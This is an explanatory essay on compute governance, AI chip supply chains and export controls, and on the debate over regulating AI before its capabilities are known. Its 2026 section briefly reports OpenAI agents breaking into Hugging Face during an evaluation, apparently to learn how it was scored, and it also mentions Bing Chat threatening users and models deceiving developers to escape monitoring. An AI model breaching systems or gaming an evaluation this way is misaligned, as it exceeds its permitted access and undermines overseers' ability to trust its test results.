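# Regulating AI before its capabilities are understood, and what limits on AI chips could achieve

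## What do chips have to do with regulating AI?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power, or *compute*, that developers need to train and run AI systems. Most of that compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, which gives governments a place to intervene. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most advanced chips to China.

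Some people hold that governments cannot regulate AI well until it is clear what advanced systems can do. Others reply that officials can count chips today without knowing what next year's models will be able to do.

### How developers train and run a model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in text split into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. A program then measures the error, calculates which way to shift each parameter to reduce it, and shifts them all slightly. This stage of training, called pre-training, runs over trillions of tokens.

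*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI handled the next stage, post-training. The company first trained specialist versions of its model for mathematics, coding and other fields, using chosen examples and then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The company then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do.

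Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the same function without the corrections. The model computes one token of its answer, adds that token to the input, and computes the next. Every answer therefore requires new arithmetic for as long as the model stays in service.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP that went into training is a model's training compute. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is a different quantity.) Few developers publish the total, but a simple formula gives a decent estimate:

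training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

EleutherAI, a research group, splits the six operations into two parts. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find the corrections takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters on any one token. For those models, only the active parameters count, according to *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

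DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a convenient example because DeepSeek published the numbers. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them for each token, and went through 33 trillion tokens in pre-training:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out post-training, and the formula ignores some of the computation that relates distant tokens to one another, so the true total is higher. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically get 30–50% of that peak, because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips. At 40%, V4-Pro's pre-training would take a single H100 more than 750 years, or ten thousand H100s about four weeks.

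Developers also plan around the amount of computation available to them. The team that built A.X K2, part of a South Korean government programme, started with 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips and about 70 days. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team treated the total computation the chips could do in that time as fixed and designed the model to fit it.

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For V4-Pro, that is roughly 98 billion FLOP per token, which is trivial for one answer. But once the model has processed about 100 trillion tokens for users, inference has taken as much computation as pre-training did. V4-Pro's parameters also fill 800 gigabytes of memory, even at four bits each. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so each copy of the model needs at least three chips, and a popular service needs many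 copies.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power that the company had about 1.7 million.

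### Why compute does not settle what a model can do

Benchmark scores rise fairly predictably with compute within a family of models built the same way at different sizes. Epoch AI finds a weaker link across models with different designs and training data. V4-Pro is far more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, yet its estimated compute, given above, is less than half of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that analysts attribute to GPT-4.

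DeepSeek did it again within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a new base model with at most 16 billion active parameters performed about as well as V4-Pro's base model, which has 49 billion. The developers partly credit better selection of training data. The company ran the tests itself, but the relevant comparison here is between its own models, and it tested them under the same settings.

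Particular abilities are harder to predict than average scores. Pre-training reduces a model's error in predicting text, and along the way the model picks up skills that nobody specified. Macgillivray, a former US official, gives an early example in *What We Don’t Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (2024). Models did no better than chance at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, then became much better, and nobody had a way to predict when the jump would come. Macgillivray adds that developers are often surprised by what their own new models can do.

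Choices made after pre-training add to the uncertainty. A developer can let a model write out more reasoning before it answers, which takes more inference compute. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the small V4-Flash, when allowed to reason for longer, achieved results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks, although it still trailed on factual knowledge and the most complex agent tasks. A regulator could not have learned this from the two models' training compute alone.

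### Where the chips come from

An advanced AI chip passes through several companies, mostly in different countries, before anyone trains a model on it.

**Design.** Nvidia leads AI chip design by a wide margin. AMD sells competing chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the supply chain, puts the leading firm's share of AI chips at 86%. Three firms hold 74% of the market for the specialised software that engineers use to lay out the circuits.

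**Lithography machines** print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

**Fabrication.** TSMC, in Taiwan, uses the machines to make the processor itself, known as the logic die. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. Its share of the market for making chips to other firms' designs, including older types, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

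**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** A processor this fast would sit idle if data reached it slowly, so manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stacks right beside it. Three companies make HBM. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives their shares of revenue for the second quarter of 2026: SK hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33% and Micron (United States) 18%. Samsung had only 21% a quarter earlier, so the ranking can change quickly even while there are still only three makers.

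**Packaging** then places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with wiring dense enough to carry data between them at the required speed. TSMC also does about 90% of this work, according to Akimitsu's figures. Packaging happens roughly eight weeks before a finished chip ships, and fabrication of the logic die happens roughly sixteen weeks before.

**Servers.** Contract manufacturers build the chips into servers and racks. The largest, Taiwan's Foxconn, has been building factories in Mexico and Texas to make AI servers for Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*, reports that the company aims to make half of the world's AI servers.

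**Data centres.** Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They use some of it themselves and rent out much of the rest, including to AI developers.

Market power is most concentrated in the middle of this chain. Akimitsu compares the steps using the US competition authorities' index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Cloud computing scores 1,410, below the authorities' 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Packaging scores 8,100 and EUV lithography scores 10,000.

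Output from these few suppliers already limits how many chips anyone can have. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic dies were easier to get because AI chip designers could outbid TSMC's phone and PC customers for capacity on its advanced lines. China is building its own supply chain, and it has some leverage over everyone else's because it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

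### Where a rule can apply

A government can regulate AI at four points between the factory and the user. The first is the chip, where a rule governs who may buy it or where it may go, and takes effect before any training begins.

The next stage is the training run, for which the European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Extra legal duties apply to models trained with more compute than that. V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute falls just short of the threshold, and post-training, which the estimate omits, could push the total over it. Such rules depend on developers reporting their compute honestly, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking those reports.

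A rule can also apply to the finished model, for instance by requiring safety tests before release. The UK's AI Security Institute runs such tests by agreement with developers but has no legal power to require them. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the rule has to be applied before the developer publishes it, because nobody can recall the copies afterward.

Finally, a government may regulate use by forbidding or restricting what people do with a model, regardless of who built it or how much compute that took. Macgillivray would hold AI to higher standards in areas such as policing, housing and insurance, where it could seriously affect people's rights, opportunities or access to things they need.

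Regulators who intervene earlier need to know less about AI capabilities, but their rules are less precise. The same H100 can train a chatbot or a weather model, so a limit on H100s affects both. A rule about police use of face recognition is much more precisely targeted, but someone must first know that the system exists and what it does.

### Kinds of chip control

Governments have used export controls more than any other kind of limit on chips. An export control forbids sending listed goods to certain places, buyers or uses without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for chips. A purchase limit caps how many chips, or how much compute, a buyer or a country may acquire or hold. A country could face both, with a licence needed for each shipment and a cap on the total.

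Both leave gaps. A buyer can resell a legally purchased chip to someone the rules exclude, which officials call diversion. A company that cannot import chips may still rent remote access to chips in another country's data centre. Rules on shipping do not cover this access unless the government extends them.

Reporting duties and registers address the first gap by recording where chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, describes a strict version in which inspectors would track every relevant chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in an approved facility. Inspectors would need a way to tell AI chips from ordinary ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points to AI chips' large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity and specialised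 circuits for multiplying matrices. It proposes that monitoring start with the makers of memory and logic dies.

The remaining kind is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of a chip or server that reports on its use or restricts it, such as a meter that counts operations and stops the chip when a licence runs out. Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level measures by how close they are to working. Cloud companies' billing records, which show who used how many chips and for how long, are available now, while tamper-resistant meters on the chip still need research and development. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the count.

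## Is it too early to regulate AI?

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the most advanced AI models from causing catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage. Most of its supporters agreed that no model then available posed such a threat, so the dispute was over whether to legislate for models that did not exist yet. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball (2024), a policy writer who later spent five months in the White House as the main writer of its AI Action Plan, argued that the state should wait. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on empirical evidence.

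The full case for waiting has four premises:

- Lawmakers cannot target harms that they cannot describe.
- Early statutes are hard to undo.
- The cost of complying falls on useful work.
- Evidence of danger will come in time to act on it.

The argument depends most on the premise that evidence will come too late. If that is true, waiting could be worse than regulating early, even if early rules are clumsy and expensive.

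### Harms that nobody can describe yet

In a December 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ball gave the example that AI models are poor at learning new skills on the job. Developers might fix this by letting a model consult a much longer record of what it has seen. That would not change the model's parameters, and it would call for much the same rules as before. Or they might find a way for the model to keep adjusting its parameters while people use it, in which case a safety test done before release would no longer describe the model in use. Ball did not want to write law that assumed either outcome.

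Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 (in an interview reposted by Today in the Markets) that regulating leading AI models was like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. According to TechSpot, he had made the same point earlier that year with turbojets and 1930. He thought the debate about human extinction was premature until somebody could design "a system that can even rival a cat" at learning.

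This is a good argument against detailed safety rules for a machine that nobody has designed, but a weaker one against regulation in general, because people were already flying in 1925. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, so its officials had three decades of experience when jet airliners entered service there. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson from aviation. He wants the government to require technical tests of the most capable models, as it does for airplanes, and to block the release of those that fail, Coin Insider reported.

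Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or from a known set of possibilities, as a poker player does with a deck of cards. They say this is why experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They call the risk that an AI system might cause a catastrophe by acting against its users' and developers' intent "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements settled the question.

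They conclude from this that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore think a licence to develop AI models would need a much better justification than public spending on defences against misuse, because the spending restricts nobody.

### Statutes that outlive their reasons

Badly aimed rules do more harm the longer they last, and Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislatures rarely correct them quickly. Once a statute passes, companies reorganise around it, and people who make a living from compliance have a reason to defend it. A rule in one large market can also spread to others. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers met it with potentially toxic flame retardants whose harm to health became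 clear only later.

The European Union has already had trouble fitting its AI rules to newer systems. It wrote its AI Act for systems with a specific purpose, then added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but nobody adapted the definition of "serious incident" to models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI left one incident unreported in May 2026, which LawAI thinks may be partly due to uncertainty about what the duty covers.

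Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about legal categories. If a law classes all AI in insurance as high-risk, the same rules apply to a program that decides claims and to one that turns scanned forms into text.

Dickinson and Frazier suggest some remedies. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature finds evidence for renewing it. A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, such as the agency in charge having staff who can judge the reports it will receive. A statute can also require a later review of its own effects. In principle, these measures answer most of the objection. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will use them, since voters reward visible action. They would rather rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. A court can decide whether a company sold a defective product or published a falsehood without an AI statute,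 and lawsuits also bring out facts.

But courts usually act after the injury, and compensation is worth little if the culprit cannot pay it. Ball himself made fun of relying on liability to deal with misuse. "The terrorist is liable for the pandemic," he told 80,000 Hours, joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda.

### Costs to useful work

Dickinson and Frazier warn about paperwork by citing the environmental impact statements that US law requires for many federal projects. An average one may cost $250,000 to $2 million, and government auditors found little information on whether the benefits justify the expense.

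LeCun was more concerned about competition. He warned that early regulation would strengthen the largest technology companies, and he blamed the calls for it on firms that thought only they could be trusted with AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so it had something to lose from rules on open release. Delays also cost developers money. Ball wrote in June 2026 that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026).

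Restrictions can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. If developers train a model to refuse to look for software flaws, the engineers who would fix those flaws lose a tool, while a determined attacker can train another model. Kapoor and Narayanan give a historical example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. But the case also counts against the claim that early rules cannot be undone, because court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions.

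How much this matters depends on the rule. Holding back a new model for three months could cost its developer a large part of the revenue it was counting on, while registering the model with an agency costs almost nothing. Even regular audits can be fairly cheap. Ball (2026) estimates in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that listed companies pay their financial auditors less than 0.1% of revenue on average.

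### Will the evidence come in time?

In his 2024 essay, Ball listed what people would have to believe in order to think that waiting was too dangerous:

1. Models will leap from doing little harm to enabling catastrophes.
2. Those models will be out of control. A developer might publish one openly from the start, or keep it closed but guard it badly. Open developers might rush to match a dangerous closed model, or a malicious group might train its own.
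3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap fairly believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the value of the target as well as the skill of the attacker, so a model that became just good enough to help could do a great deal of harm. He thought the rest unlikely. Closed developers can watch how people use their models and cut off abusers, and companies like Meta would not want to release something catastrophic. The government imposed sweeping controls within weeks during the pandemic, though it may be slow to act on the federal debt or immigration. In an extreme case, it could seize the laboratories' computers under the Defense Production Act.

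The danger depends on all three beliefs being true, but a sudden leap would make the other two more likely, because it would leave developers less time to build safeguards and officials less time to react. If the beliefs were independent and each had a one-in-three chance, they would all be true only one time in 27. Because they are linked, the chance is higher than that. The case for early action also doesn't require governments to be indifferent. A government can care a great deal and still act late, or act badly because it has to improvise.

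Narayanan and Kapoor also expect plenty of warning, but their reason is that organisations adopt technology slowly. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A system would also have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, and they expect a badly behaved system to fail at that stage. In their 2026 essay, they point out that this argument doesn't cover attackers, who can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

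### When a demand for evidence prevents it

All of this assumes that any evidence of danger from AI will reach the people who need it, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think it often will not. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies against recording dangers in writing, because the documents could later help someone suing them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

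A government that insists on strong proof before it passes any rule may therefore never get the proof. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues propose treating limits on what developers may do (substantive regulation) differently from requirements about how they do it (process regulation). In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a mandatory nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because labels and reports are how regulators learn about what they regulate.

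They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outside parties, records of computing power used, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government institute that studies AI.

Casper and colleagues also distrust the demand for evidence because of who has made it before. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." In 1990 Fred Singer, an opponent of climate action, wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. The paper prints both remarks without labels next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, and the three are hard to tell apart. S. J. Green, who had helped British American Tobacco run its campaign of delay, later called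 the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay." Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors of a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

This history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence, but it does not show that Ball or Narayanan is wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas even supporters of SB 1047 had little evidence beyond forecasts in 2024. The AI industry is also more divided than the tobacco industry was. Amodei wants mandatory testing. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would build on state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Yet OpenAI's president helps fund a political group trying to get state AI laws overridden, according to Stan's *AI lobbying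 is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026).

The argument about process rules is a stronger objection to waiting, and several people who argued for waiting have accepted it. Narayanan and Kapoor call for "evidence-seeking policies" and support transparency requirements, failure reporting and whistleblower protection. In 2025 Ball backed SB 53, California's milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

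Dickinson and Frazier are less willing. They warn that if nobody in government can evaluate the reports, paperwork will pile up without improving understanding. That risk is real, but it seems to be a reason to hire evaluators rather than do without reports, and their own sunrise clause would allow time to hire them.

### What happened in 2026

The year 2026 was the first serious test of whether evidence would come in time. By May, Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the Trump administration's view of AI risk, according to Scaling Laws (2026), a law podcast. In early June the president signed an order setting up officially voluntary tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models then available. Within weeks the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies. In *What Should Be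 Done* (2026), Ball called the result a licensing system in practice.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the announcement, withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

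All this happened before Congress passed any binding law on frontier AI. In late November, Rubenstein's *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) still urged the states to act without waiting for a federal law. Three states had already passed their own laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Ball was partly right. Clear warnings came before any catastrophe, and the administration acted even before the break-in. But he had also hoped that evidence would lead Congress to write a better law. Instead, the administration relied on improvised executive action, and Ball had discussed on Scaling Laws in May why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make such vetting mandatory. Improvised action is a poor outcome for anyone who wanted to wait in order to avoid heavy-handed rules. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned the same spring that governments failing to prepare for AI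 risks by ordinary means would later be forced into more onerous ones.

Congress could still act within the 6 to 18 months that Ball had in mind, which would run from January 2027 to January 2028 if counted from the break-in. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that members of the incoming Congress want strict regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, wants them to settle for modest federal rules.

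The break-in is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, because it happened during a developer's evaluation. No hospital or bank had to trust the agents with anything first, so the gradual vetting that Narayanan and Kapoor count on had no chance to work. This is only one case, and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

An earlier federal law might not have prevented the incident, because registering a model or publishing a safety plan does not secure the computers used to test it. Process rules would mainly have changed who learned about such events and when. The public heard about the cryptographic weaknesses because two companies decided to announce them. The companies had good reason to keep the details secret, since attackers could use them. Casper and colleagues allow for this in their scheme, which gives the authorities full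 documents and the public redacted ones.

The courts have also become involved, as Dickinson and Frazier would prefer. On November 16, four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI over it, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The cryptography findings favour acting early in one respect, because a precaution against quantum computers turned out to be useful against AI. Ball told 80,000 Hours that government should generally react to problems rather than anticipate them, but he made an exception for codes that can withstand quantum computers. Mathematicians knew that a powerful enough quantum computer would break existing codes, so the US government set new standards before anyone had built one. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses their models found do not affect those standards, and both companies are now switching to them sooner than planned.

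### How much evidence is enough?

Ball comes closest to giving a number for how much confidence regulation requires. He will invest his own money based on a forecast, but 60 or 70% confidence does not seem to him enough to recommend policies that affect many other people. Yet a new capability helped change his mind about legislation, without any harm having occurred. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was within sight. That conclusion, along with conversations with people on the other side, helped persuade him to support SB 53, a disclosure law.

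Dean Ball sets a high bar for government rules that prescribe particular safeguards. In February 2026 he still opposed mandatory safety standards because he doubted that officials could write good ones, but he wanted independent experts to check whether AI companies kept their own promises. By June he was proposing that the government certify those auditors, according to SmarterX. That month he also announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on its policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a stake in how AI companies are regulated.

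In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, a reply to Thompson (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose a sliding scale. A measure needs stronger justification if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They fairly criticise Thompson, who favours stronger intervention, for not saying where the restrictions would stop, but they do not say what evidence would persuade them to begin restricting AI. Casper and colleagues are no more specific about bans, saying only that ignorance is not necessarily a decisive reason to delay one.

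LeCun's cat test is at least definite, but it measures how a system learns, and regulators need to know what the system can do. In April 2026 he was still telling audiences that language models only fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He may well be right that human-like intelligence needs a different design, but regulators relying on his test would have had no warning of the language-model agents that broke into Hugging Face.

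A more practical trigger is the first time any model shows a dangerous ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time from then until the ability is cheap and widespread an "adaptation buffer," which defenders can use to prepare. Preparing this way requires much less certainty than a ban does. But the buffer may be short, since Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Amodei would avoid picking a trigger by testing every model above a compute threshold, so that each developer has to show its model is safe enough to release.

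Kapoor and Narayanan regard US export controls on AI chips as a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. They object that the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Someone who thinks it is too early to regulate AI models can therefore still support limits on chips, if those limits work.

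## Can rules be written before capabilities are known?

Opponents of early regulation expect any rule written now to be wrong in ways nobody can foresee. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, expected much the same of all early decisions about technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he advised making decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and undo.

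### The dilemma of control

According to Collingridge, avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that it is or will be harmful and being able to change it, but people can rarely do both at once. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

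Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but it could not have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Today the damage is easy to see, but whole cities depend on cars.

A British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor cars in 1906 and thought the main one was the dust they threw up, according to Chesterman in *When to Regulate AI*. Transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. The basic mechanism of greenhouse warming has been known for more than a century, as Parson (2016) points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The commissioners may therefore have missed the climate risk more because they failed to imagine how many cars there would be than because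 they lacked the chemistry.

A rule against dust would have done nothing about carbon dioxide. But since 1904, Britain had also required owners to register their cars and display number plates, and in 2001 the government began using the register to tax new cars by their carbon dioxide emissions. The tax came far too late to prevent the harm, but the register was still useful after the government's idea of the harm had completely changed.

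Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He preferred decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to reverse. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite him usually ignore his other advice. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, for instance by relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones with specialised and expensive infrastructure. In AI, by contrast, five companies own most of the compute.

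Croy's main objection is that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can estimate how much when a technology is new. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because neither the instruments nor the idea existed. A developer can't spend everything on catching errors, and can't decide how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the errors will be. Croy concludes that some prediction is unavoidable but usually possible, because most technologies are neither a complete mystery nor understood only when it is too late.

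As of 2026, AI developers can't say when a particular ability will appear, but they know that models are getting better at finding software flaws.

Collingridge's test also applies to a decision to wait. If a government lets a developer publish an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a harmless model held back for a month can still be published afterwards. This favours early rules, but only if officials can lift them, and the history of genetic engineering shows that lifting them takes some planning.

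### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Some of them worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes for a toxin or for cancer and then escape from the laboratory, but they had almost no data. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments voluntarily, and everyone did, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). Berg and Singer had both helped organise a conference of about 150 scientists at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The conference agreed that the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's guessed risk.

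The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and required others to use secure laboratories and weakened organisms. Then the NIH relaxed them in stages, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out:

- The first revision, at the end of 1978, created a procedure for further changes. The NIH had to publish a proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director then decided.
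- In January 1980 the NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12.
- In April 1982 it relaxed the rules again but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Two scientists had proposed making them voluntary.

By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. Berg and Singer recommend handling other uncertain hazards the same way, starting with strict rules and relaxing them as knowledge comes in.

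Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the rules clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely E. coli K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The 1976 text promised frequent revision but gave no procedure for it. The rules were "practically frozen" for 30 months while the NIH defended itself in two lawsuits, wrote an environmental impact statement and held hearings. Once the NIH had a procedure, the next round of changes took about a year.

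The NIH was also able to relax the rules by itself because they were not a statute. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, proposing measures that ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete moratorium. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had passed, the NIH might have needed Congress's help to relax the rules.

AI is a harder case than recombinant DNA. The NIH could withhold money from scientists who broke the rules, but the leading AI developers raise their own. Parson describes recombinant DNA as a case of weak knowledge but strong control, and puts AI in a much less promising group of broad, loosely defined technologies for which a rule can easily cover the wrong things.

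*E. coli* K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so five years of uneventful experiments provided some evidence about the safety of the next one. But AI developers replace their models within months, so a good record for last year's model is much weaker evidence about this year's.

The biologists only had to loosen their rules. Parson argues that governments acting on weak knowledge must be able to tighten rules too, and that legislators will therefore have to leave more decisions to technical agencies, which would somewhat weaken democratic control. Tightening is probably harder than loosening, because the regulated industry will resist it. Parson also warns that the good outcome doesn't prove the scientists managed the risk well, since they may have taken a gamble and been lucky.

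### What each kind of rule requires regulators to know

Some kinds of rule need much less foresight than others.

**Disclosure and incident reports** require the least knowledge of what AI can do. Lawmakers must decide who has to report and what counts as an incident, but they don't have to know which incidents will happen. The weak point is the definition of an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares how state laws and a federal draft called the Great American AI Act define a "critical safety incident." The state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Under a definition that requires harm, a company might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody. The federal draft doesn't require harm, but it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring,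 which the state laws include.

**Expiry dates** require a guess about how soon the law will be out of date. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That is a short time for a statute, but AI can change a lot in three years. GPT-4 was the leading model three years before the draft. An expiry date can also fail if legislators renew the law without reviewing it, or if deadlock lets a useful law lapse.

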